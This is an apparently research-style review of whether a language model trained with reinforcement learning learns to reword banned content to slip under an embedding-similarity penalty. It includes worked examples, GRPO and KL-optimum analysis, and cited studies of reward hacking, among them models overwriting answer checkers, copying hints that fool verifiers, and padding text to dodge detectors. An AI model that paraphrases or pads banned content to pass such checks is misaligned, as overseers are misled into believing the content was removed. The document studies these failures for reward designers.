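# Can a language model learn to paraphrase around an embedding-similarity penalty?

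## How similarity penalties work and what counts as paraphrasing around one

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving its outputs numerical rewards and making high-reward outputs more likely. To steer the model away from certain content, designers often add a similarity penalty, which lowers an output's reward when it is too similar to a text they want to avoid. They usually measure similarity with an encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers called a sentence embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings.

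The penalty is based on a similarity score, but its designers care about meaning. The model being trained, called the policy (a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output), can reduce the penalty by dropping the unwanted content. It can also keep the content and change the wording until the score falls, which is paraphrase evasion. Researchers have tested many similar situations but rarely this exact one, so most of the evidence is indirect.

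### From a text to a similarity score

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, describe a method that reward designers still use. They started with BERT, a network that splits a text into word-sized pieces (tokens) and outputs a vector, or list of numbers, for each. Averaging these vectors gives a single vector of fixed length for the whole text. Across seven test sets, similarity scores from these averages had a rank correlation of only about 0.55 with human ratings, lower than scores from averaging older, ready-made word vectors. Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained BERT further on pairs of sentences, together with a small classifier that predicted from the two sentences' vectors whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Training on about a million pairs raised the correlation to 0.75.

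The resulting encoder is fast because it processes each text alone. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with a BERT model that takes both sentences at once, and about 5 seconds with embeddings. This speed matters because training runs score thousands of outputs. However, the encoder never compares two texts word by word, which lowered correlation by about 7 points on arguments about unfamiliar topics.

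To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, designers take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The fraction equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*RLNVR* (2025) compares new posts with successful older ones using an encoder that outputs 384 numbers per text. This invented example uses three. A model has to summarise a council meeting, but a court order forbids repeating one allegation: "The mayor took money from the builder." Suppose that sentence has the embedding (2, 1, 2), and the model writes "The mayor took cash from the builder", with the embedding (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both vectors have length 3, so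 the cosine similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. A looser rewording, "A developer paid off the head of the town", might have the embedding (3, 0, 0) and a similarity of 6/9, or 0.67. A sentence about parking charges with the embedding (−2, 2, 1) would have a similarity of 0.

Now let the model write the near-copy and follow it with an equal amount of text about parking. If the encoder averages token vectors, the result lies midway between (1, 2, 2) and (−2, 2, 1), and its similarity to the forbidden sentence is 0.52. The allegation is still there, almost word for word. (In a real encoder the added text would also shift the token vectors of the first sentence, so the arithmetic is only a sketch.)

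### Graded and thresholded penalties

Write $r(y)$ for the task reward of an output $y$, here the quality of the summary, and $s(y)$ for its similarity to the text to avoid. A graded penalty subtracts in proportion:

$$R(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, s(y)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much similarity costs. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount once the similarity passes a cut-off $\tau$:

$$R(y) = r(y) - \lambda \ \text{ if } s(y) > \tau, \qquad R(y) = r(y) \ \text{ otherwise}$$

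With $\lambda = 1$, $\tau = 0.7$ and a task reward of 1 for every summary, the near-copy earns 0.11 under the graded penalty and 0 under the thresholded one. The rewording earns 0.33 under the graded penalty and 1 under the thresholded one. The thresholded penalty therefore treats a rewording with a similarity of 0.67 the same as a sentence about parking with a similarity of 0. Above the threshold, lowering the similarity from 0.95 to 0.75 doesn't change the reward either, so the policy gets no signal that it is moving in a useful direction.

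Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect of that missing hint in a related setting. They trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model to stop mentioning facts about particular people. One reward was all or nothing, given only when no term from a forbidden list appeared; another fell gradually with the number of forbidden terms. Both produced similar levels of forgetting, but the graded reward did so up to three times faster. Both rewards are based on surface matches, so a paraphrase that avoids the listed terms receives full reward under either.

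Some rewards use mixed forms. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give no reward up to a threshold, then a reward that rises linearly to 1. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) uses steps, giving half the reward from a cosine of 0.5 and the full reward from 0.7. Both reward similarity, and negating either one makes it a penalty.

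When there are many texts to avoid, the designer also has to choose whether to penalise the similarity to the closest match, the average similarity or the sum. This choice can affect how stable the reward is. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) compares two ways of penalising a reasoning model for repeating itself. Penalising a sentence for every earlier sentence above the similarity threshold made penalties add up in long outputs and the reward vary widely, whereas penalising it only for the most similar earlier sentence was stable.

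A classifier penalty takes the same place in the formula. Replace $s(y)$ with $c(y)$, a classifier's estimate between 0 and 1 that the text is toxic, say, or machine-written:

$$R(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, c(y)$$

*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward instead of a penalty, based on the probability that a toxicity classifier labels the model's answer safe. The calculation includes no forbidden text because the classifier learned its boundary from labelled examples. The policy's situation is much the same as under a similarity penalty, since changing the wording is one way to improve its score.

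### What the training loop does with the score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the algorithm behind most of the recent experiments, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of outputs to the same prompt, often eight.
2. The reward function scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
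4. An update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. A clipping rule stops any one update from going too far.

In symbols, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - m}{\sigma}$$

where $R(y_i)$ is that output's whole reward, penalty included, $m$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its rewards. Take the four council summaries as one group:

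| Output | Similarity | Thresholded reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the allegation | 0.89 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.11 | −1.13 |
| Rewording | 0.67 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Near-copy plus parking text | 0.52 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Parking text only | 0.00 | 1 | +0.58 | 1.00 | +1.59 |

Under the threshold, the update raises the probability of the rewording, the padded copy and the clean summary equally. The graded penalty does better here only because the group happened to include a clean summary. Without that summary, the advantages of the remaining three outputs become −1.30, +0.17 and +1.13, so training favours two outputs that repeat the allegation.

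What the policy learns therefore also depends on which answers it samples. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used GRPO to try to stop Qwen2.5 models from giving away facts about ten famous people, including Karl Marx and Bruce Lee. The larger models gave those facts so consistently that all samples in a group tended to score alike, so the advantages vanished and the models learned little or nothing in most runs. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 32 did not help in pilot runs. The team first had to fine-tune the models on answers about neighbouring topics so that they would produce such answers at all. Paraphrases probably don't have this problem, because a model sampled eight times will usually make the same point in several different ways.

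Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If all eight summaries repeat the allegation, are equally good as summaries and differ in similarity only between 0.86 and 0.89, their advantages are still as large as if the similarities had differed widely. Balbastre and colleagues rounded their classifier's scores to two decimals to keep meaningless fluctuations from training the model.

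Most runs add a brake, the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy from before training:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Lambert explains that the KL penalty is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the reference model would almost never write. This discourages strings of punctuation, but it should do much less to discourage a fluent paraphrase, which the reference model might well have written.

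### Four ways a penalised score can fall

The policy can make the council summary less similar to the forbidden allegation by dropping the allegation and reporting the rest of the meeting, which is what the designers wanted. It can also say the same thing in other words ("A developer paid off the head of the town"), which is paraphrase evasion. Or it can leave the allegation unchanged and dilute it with irrelevant text, which is padding. The filler need not be words, since the model in *GenBreak* (2025) raised a diversity score by abusing punctuation that a gibberish detector missed.

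Semantic drift is harder to spot. The penalty has removed the allegation, and the summary no longer mentions the mayor, but it also reports that parking charges will rise when the council voted to cut them. If the task reward measures only fluency, for instance, this error doesn't affect the reward.

One early experiment seems to have gone through nearly all of this in sequence. In *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, Kassem (2023) tried to stop small GPT-Neo models (125 million to 2.7 billion parameters) from reciting their training data. Each model received 50 tokens of a training text to continue, and the reward was higher the less the continuation resembled the true one. Kassem tried two measures of similarity: BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings token by token. Training used PPO, an older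 algorithm related to GRPO that uses a learned estimate of expected reward instead of the group average.

At first the policy output the same continuation in capitals or in lower case. Then it changed single words and numbers, then several words at once, and eventually it rephrased whole phrases or replaced them with similar ones. When training went on too long, the text drifted away from the original meaning, and some outputs were rows of question marks or one word repeated. Training used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.2$ throughout. With BERTScore as the reward, the largest model's average distance from the true continuation, measured as 100 minus BLEU, rose from 27 to 62, while perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model, rose from 1.9 to 4.5.

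This is the closest thing in the literature to a penalty for resembling banned text, and it does show a policy trying to change wording before substance. However, Kassem wanted the policy to paraphrase and used the term loosely. The paper's own example replaces "187 bob street" with "12 red street", which changes the content because it is a different address. The order of stages also comes from watching outputs during training. The reported measurements are word overlap and perplexity, which don't show whether a rephrased passage still revealed the same information, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was evasion.

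### Why the score alone cannot settle it

In the training log, the penalty falls and the reward rises whether the model writes a clean summary or successfully paraphrases around the penalty. Paraphrasing around the penalty is a form of reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a measured reward is hackable relative to the true goal if switching from some policy to another raises the expected measured reward but lowers the expected true reward. The council penalty is hackable by that definition, because a policy that always pads the allegation scores better than one that sometimes repeats it without padding and sometimes leaves it out.

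The gap between the share of answers a checker accepts and the share that are correct can become very large. In one set of GRPO runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the automatic checker that supplied the reward accepted 69.5% of answers before reinforcement learning and 99.4% after it, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

So the meaning needs a separate check. The most direct one is to show human readers the output and ask whether it still conveys the allegation. This is slow and expensive, so most papers use models instead.

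An entailment score estimates whether one text follows from another, and computing it in both directions can separate cases that have similar cosine scores. A faithful paraphrase and the forbidden sentence entail each other. A padded copy entails the forbidden sentence, but the forbidden sentence does not entail the added material. Neither a clean summary nor a drifted one entails the allegation, so telling them apart requires comparing them with the record of the meeting.

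The remaining option is to use a held-out scorer, which is an encoder, classifier or judge that played no part in the reward. The threshold used in training means little on a different scorer, and a scorer closely related to the training one may miss the same paraphrases. But if the training score drops a lot while the score from an unrelated scorer hardly drops, that is good evidence of evasion.

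Balbastre and colleagues used a held-out judge to find differences between models that a standard benchmark of forgetting mostly missed. They trained models under four different rewards, then had a language model that played no role in training label answers to fresh questions, including whether each answer revealed facts specific to the person. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the benchmark's score for remembered facts fell by 0.22 under a reward that banned listed terms and discouraged refusals, and by 0.26 under a reward for refusing. But the judge found that the model trained on the banned-terms reward still leaked facts in 45% of its answers for the typical target, while the model trained to refuse leaked in none because it refused everything. Across model sizes, the banned-terms reward left leakage between 31% and 58%, compared with nearly 100% before any training. These results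 resemble the council example only slightly, because the reward used a word list with a classifier, and some leaking answers may have contained listed words. Balbastre and colleagues do note, however, that aliases and paraphrases can pass such a list.

Two measures of copying can move in opposite directions even when the model isn't trained with a reward. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activations of a 2.8-billion-parameter model reduced exact copying of training text, while the share of outputs that were not exact copies but had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original rose from 0.307 to 0.356. Part of that rise may come from how outputs are categorized, since an exact copy that changes by one word moves from the first category to the second. That output still has almost the same content, so a designer who cares about content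 would still count it as copying.

### Three uses of similarity in a reward

Experiments differ in what they compare the output with, and this determines how much we can learn from them about banned content. Kassem's is one of the few that penalized similarity to a fixed text the model should not reproduce.

Far more of the work penalises similarity to other outputs, either earlier ones or the rest of the current group. This amounts to a novelty reward, which designers use to keep models from giving the same answer every time. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) scales down the reward of mathematical solutions whose embeddings resemble others in the group. A baseline method in *Creative Priming* (2026) rewards each response for its average cosine distance from its neighbours, and Zheng and colleagues penalise a model that writes attack prompts for repeating its earlier ones. A policy can defeat all of these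 methods by wording one idea in several ways, so they are the best available stand-in for the banned-content case. To limit abuse, *DSDR* (2026) grants its diversity bonus only to correct answers and caps it, and *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) counts diversity only among rewrites that still fit the task.

The comparison is limited because the texts to avoid change as the policy changes, and no particular content is banned. A policy that can generate several good ideas can therefore satisfy the penalty by switching ideas instead of rewording one. When content is banned, the task may require that same content, and rewording it can then be the only way to earn both rewards.

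The remaining use rewards similarity to a source, such as a reference translation, instead of penalising it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on Tibetan this way, with a frozen encoder as the scorer. They expected that text mixing languages could still score well because the encoder was multilingual, so they added a rule that checks the script. The risk with this kind of reward is the reverse of paraphrase evasion, in that similarity stays high while the text goes wrong. Such experiments can show whether optimisation finds text whose similarity score doesn't reflect its meaning. They don't establish whether a policy trained under a penalty would find text that keeps the meaning but scores low.

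## What theory predicts about rewording under a penalty

Training with a KL penalty has a known end point. If the policy could take any form and training ran until no further change helped, the probability of each output $y$ would be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the output's probability before training, $R(y)$ its reward with the penalty included, $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty, and $Z$ the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every output keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

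To see why, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the training objective as

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi$ is from $\pi^*$ and equals zero only when the two match. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. One of its examples is a dialogue system that must never curse. The ideal policy gives zero probability to every text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Those other texts, including politely worded insults, therefore become slightly more likely.

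### Why a threshold invites paraphrase

This version of the council summary example uses new numbers and allows only three outputs. The policy can state the allegation directly, paraphrase it, or write a different summary that leaves it out. Leaving it out halves the task reward, because the allegation was the main news of the meeting. Let $\beta$ be 0.1.

| Output | Starting probability | Similarity | Task reward |
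|---|---|---|---|
| Direct wording | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.09 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Different summary | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.8 and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty applies only to the direct wording. The rewards for the direct wording, the paraphrase and the different summary are 0, 1 and 0.5, and the exponential factors are 1, about 22,026 and about 148. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.9, 1,982 and 1.5, so the paraphrase ends up with 99.9% of the total. The direct wording falls from 90% to 0.05%, which would look like success in a training log. The different summary also becomes rarer, falling from 1% to 0.07%.

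The paraphrase and the different summary are both under the threshold, so $\lambda$ appears in neither reward. The paraphrase therefore stays about 1,300 times as likely as the different summary, whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 1,000.

The designer could instead lower the threshold to 0.7. With $\lambda = 2$, the different summary would then get almost all of the probability if these three outputs were the only ones. But if the policy could also write a looser paraphrase with a similarity of 0.65, full task reward and a starting probability of one in 10,000, that paraphrase would get about 60%.

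The gap in task reward makes these results more extreme, but the paraphrase would be more likely even without it. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that two outputs with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other at the optimum, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. If the different summary earned the same task reward as the paraphrase, the paraphrase would still be nine times as likely. Dymetman works out the case where outputs only pass or fail. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the original model restricted to passing outputs. In his toy example, three passing outputs start at 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 and end at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

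So a thresholded penalty favours the passing outputs that the original model was already most likely to write. If that model reported the allegation 99% of the time, most passing outputs will probably report it in other words. The result is the same whether the 9% belongs to one paraphrase or is split among a thousand with the same similarity and task reward.

Dymetman notes that without a KL penalty, a pass-or-fail reward doesn't distinguish between policies that always pass. A policy that always paraphrases the allegation and one that always leaves it out would both score 1.

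### When a graded penalty favours the different answer

A graded penalty charges the paraphrase more than the different summary, so here $\lambda$ does affect the choice between them.

| Penalty | Direct wording | Paraphrase | Different summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Threshold of 0.8, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.07% |
| Graded, $\lambda = 1$ | 62% | 37% | 1% |
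| Graded, $\lambda = 2$ | 14% | 51% | 35% |
| Graded, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |

At $\lambda = 1$ the main effect is to quadruple the share of paraphrases. To find where the different summary overtakes the paraphrase, use the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues give for any two outputs $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

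Let $a$ be the paraphrase and $b$ the different summary. The starting odds are 9 to 1. The difference in reward is $(1 - 0.74\lambda) - (0.5 - 0.40\lambda)$, or $0.5 - 0.34\lambda$. The two outputs are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero:

$$\log 9 + \frac{0.5 - 0.34\lambda}{0.1} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{0.5 + 0.1\log 9}{0.34} \approx 2.1$$

In general, the extra penalty on the paraphrase has to exceed its advantage in task reward plus $\beta$ times the logarithm of its starting odds. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the same condition in a simulation by varying $\beta$. They used two outputs with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the better one was less likely at the start. They calculated that the preference should switch at a $\beta$ of 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

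The 0.34 in the denominator is the gap in similarity between the two outputs, and it matters a lot. If the paraphrase had a similarity of 0.45 instead of 0.74, the crossover would move from 2.1 to about 14. If it scored 0.40 or less, no value of $\lambda$ would favour the different summary. (When a penalty averages over many forbidden texts, similarity to any one of them also counts for only a fraction of $\lambda$.)

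A weaker KL penalty lowers the crossover, but it also makes the paraphrase the most likely output at a much smaller $\lambda$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the paraphrase is the most likely output for $\lambda$ between about 1.3 and 2.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, that range is about 0.01 to 1.5.

If $\lambda$ is too high, the policy can avoid the penalty by going off topic. We can add a fourth output, text about something else entirely, with no similarity, no task reward and a starting probability of one in 10,000. It overtakes the different summary at $\lambda \approx 2.4$ and has about 91% of the probability at $\lambda = 3$. The different summary is then the most likely output only when $\lambda$ is between 2.1 and 2.4, a range that a designer who doesn't know these numbers in advance could easily miss.

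*Multi-Reward Hacking* analyses a simplified model of GRPO in which two pass-or-fail rewards are added together with equal weight. It proves that if one reward is easier to earn, the policy converges to the behaviour that earns it, even when it starts out favouring the harder task. One of the paper's models, rewarded for both correctness and brevity, answered a question about remainders in eight tokens and got it wrong. Under a similarity penalty, low similarity is often the easier reward, since almost any off-topic text earns it.

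### Hackable rewards

The definition of hackability mentioned earlier has a precise form. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

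For the council summary, let $J_1$ be the measured reward with the threshold at 0.8. Let $J_2$ be the true reward, which is 0 for any output that conveys the allegation and 0.5 for the different summary. From the original model to the optimum, average $J_1$ rises from 0.095 to 0.999, while average $J_2$ falls from 0.005 to 0.0004. The pair is therefore hackable, and training moves the policy toward higher measured reward and lower true reward.

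Hackability alone is a weak objection to a reward, however. Skalse and colleagues note that it is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they prove that if policies may randomise freely, two reward functions are unhackable only when one is constant or both rank all policies identically. In one of their examples, replacing a bell-shaped true reward with a step function seems harmless but still makes hacking possible. The graded penalty with $\lambda = 3$ is hackable too. A policy that always paraphrases has a higher measured reward than one that writes the different summary a tenth of the time and the direct wording otherwise (−1.22 against −1.65), but a lower true reward (0 against 0.05). Yet the optimum under that penalty raises the true reward from 0.005 to about 0.48.

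Laidlaw and colleagues later gave a definition that separates these cases better, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). A measured reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the original model, but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the original model did. The threshold is hackable by this definition, because the correlation is about 0.14 and always paraphrasing earns a true reward of 0 instead of 0.005. The graded penalty with $\lambda = 3$ isn't, at least while the policy has only the three outputs.

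### What happens on the way to the optimum

Real training takes small steps from sampled outputs and may never get near the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised version with exact updates and a separate adjustable number for each output. Leaving out the KL penalty, the odds between outputs $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

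$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of output $i$ and $A_i$ is its reward minus the current average. Each output's push is multiplied by its own probability, so common outputs grow faster than rare ones with the same advantage.

Starting probabilities matter even when the optimum is good. With the graded penalty at $\lambda = 3$, the paraphrase starts with an advantage of 0.48 and a probability of 0.09, which gives a push of 0.043. The different summary has about twice the advantage, 1.00, but its push is only 0.010 because its probability is 0.01. Under the equation, the paraphrase passes 90% while the different summary is still below 3%, and the different summary overtakes it much later.

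*Verifier Errors in RLVR* asks more generally when wrong answers that an automatic checker accepts, which it calls hacks, multiply during training. It divides outputs into correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, and assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Each group has a direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that group's probability fastest. Let $u$ be the direction for hacks minus the direction for correct answers, and $v$ the direction for correct answers minus the direction for rejected ones. If $q$ is the share of hacks among accepted answers, that share grows exactly when

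$$u \cdot v + q\,\|u\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacks even more. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common.

With the threshold at 0.8, the different summary is the correct answer, the paraphrase is the hack, and the checker rejects the direct wording. If the model's parameters tie the paraphrase closely to the direct wording, any update that makes the direct wording less likely also makes the paraphrase less likely. The first term of the condition is then strongly negative, and the share of hacks shrinks. If the parameters let the model adjust the two separately, the second term matters more, and it starts out large because $q$ is 0.9. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the model has learned that the two sentences say the same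 thing in a way that makes training updates carry over from one to the other.

In the paper's simulations of small artificial decision problems, how correctness changed depended on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start. When that share was a tenth, correctness rose throughout. At three tenths it rose and then fell, and at half it fell from the beginning. The measured reward rose in all three cases.

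The earlier language-model runs, in which correctness fell to 2.2% while almost every answer passed, used a deliberately simple task. A half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table, and the checker tested only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint counted as a hack. Fine-tuning had already taught the model both to solve the task and to copy the hint. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, hacks grew from 39% to 97% of answers, with the same pattern in all five repetitions.

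That is much worse than expected from the KL-regularised optimum. If correct answers and hacks had kept their relative odds, the share of hacks among accepted answers would have stayed near its starting value of 56%, but it reached 98%. These runs show how far training can depart from the formula, but they don't predict how far it will depart under a similarity penalty, because they had no KL penalty and copying a hint is easier than working through a table.

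Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, identify one cause of such departures. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem, and varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, the wrong answer made up about 13% of the probability on accepted answers for an average problem. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one, it ended at 16% on average, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the shared answer's percentage rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer.

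This happens because training on every problem updates the same parameters. Training on one problem makes an answer more likely on all problems if it is correct for that one, and less likely if it is not. For a similarity penalty, this suggests that tricks that work on every prompt, such as padding or a writing style that the encoder always scores low, should spread more easily than a euphemism that works for only one allegation. Li and colleagues used a network with about 100,000 parameters and a hundred possible answers, so the prediction is only a reasonable guess.

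### What the theory leaves open

These predictions take the similarities as given, so they don't establish whether a paraphrase exists that keeps the meaning, still does the task and scores low enough to matter. That depends on the encoder and on how much freedom the task allows. A poem can be reworded far more freely than a legal citation. Some experiments with AI-text detectors also allow little rewording, because the rewrite must stay close to a source text.

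Training can reinforce a usable paraphrase only after the policy has written it. The formula for the optimum assigns every output a probability, however rare the output was at the start. But *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes very unlikely outputs as "effectively invisible" when a run draws a finite number of samples. At the starting probabilities in the worked example, a group of eight samples has a 53% chance of containing the paraphrase and an 8% chance of containing the different summary. The looser paraphrase that took 60% of the probability after the threshold was lowered would appear in about one in 1,250 groups.

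*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by editing the puzzle or the program that checked the answer. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Most of the larger ones now cheated, one of them in 96% of its final answers, though Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever did. The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned model that the team examined closely overwrote the checking program, while one that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the target number.

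Rewording is much less exotic than tampering with a test, and the policy probably doesn't need to be shown how to do it, because any model trained on ordinary text has seen the same thing said in many ways. Token-level results also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly promotes wording that was already plausible under the model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at the positions where a model's predictions had changed most during training. With a training method designed to encourage exploration, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices at those positions had started with a probability below 0.01. With another method, almost none had. Paraphrases often consist of tokens that are already plausible, which is a reason to expect them early in training. The answer that designers want may be rarer, as it was for Balbastre and colleagues, who had to fine-tune their larger models before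 they would produce it at all.

Training may also stop before these tendencies fully develop. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from the original model. They yield more measured reward at the same distance, but no more true reward. Whether stopping early helps depends on what the policy learns first. In the simulations that began with three tenths hacks, a well-timed stop would have ended training when correctness peaked. In the council example with $\lambda = 3$, stopping early could leave a policy that paraphrases the allegation nine times out of ten, although a longer run would have led it to drop the allegation.

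## Tests of encoders and classifiers without a trained policy

The council example used invented similarities, and its outcome depended heavily on them. Real scores depend on the encoder as much as on the texts. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, compared English Wikipedia texts with unrelated texts and with simplified versions of themselves, which serve as rough paraphrases. The average cosines were:

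| Encoder | Unrelated text | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.97 |

With the nomic encoder, an average rewrite scores 0.90. Liang and colleagues made another encoder from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a general language model, by averaging its token vectors. With that encoder, a score of 0.90 is only about one standard deviation above unrelated text and more than two below an average rewrite.

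Embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have a cosine well above 0. The cone's width depends on how developers trained the encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosines from several encoders with human similarity ratings, rescaled to 0–1, for 1,379 sentence pairs. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had average ratings of 0.70 to 0.76 with three of the encoders, but only about 0.2 with e5-base-v2 and gte-base. People rated 24.5% of all pairs 0.8 or higher, while a cosine threshold of 0.8 would flag 17.5% with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base.

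The six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, so they differ mostly in the scale of their scores. Tacheny fitted an increasing curve from each encoder's cosines to the human ratings. Depending on the encoder, between 29% and 73% of the pairs above a threshold of 0.8 were truly similar before this correction, and between 79% and 86% were afterwards. But an increasing curve never changes which of two texts scores higher, so it can't help when a paraphrase of the allegation scores lower than a harmless sentence.

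Scale also affects graded penalties. An average rewrite's similarity to the original is 0.54 higher than an unrelated text's with the nomic encoder, but only 0.26 higher with e5-base-v2. Switching from nomic to e5-base-v2 without changing $\lambda$ therefore roughly halves the penalty's effect.

### High scores for different meanings

Adding "not" to a sentence often changes its embedding less than paraphrasing it. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which people rated as almost equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Nine encoders scored this paraphrase between 0.82 and 0.95, and a simple negation of the first sentence between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight of them scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. The effect was weaker across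 a large benchmark, where the paraphrase outscored the negation 77% of the time when people had rated the two sentences as nearly equivalent. When people had rated them as only roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher slightly more than half the time.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested more kinds of change on 29 encoders. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters the graph by a fixed rule and generates a new sentence from it. They kept only sentences that an entailment model confidently labelled as contradicting the original. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 and found that almost all had changed meaning. The altered sentence scored at least as high in similarity to the original as a true paraphrase did in 31% of cases when the program substituted an antonym, 29% when it added a negation and 21% when it swapped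 roles, as in "the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger".

Errors like these also occur in working software. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a filter that is supposed to reject a rewritten instruction when its cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60. All 56 edits that changed the meaning passed, with scores of at least 0.83. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

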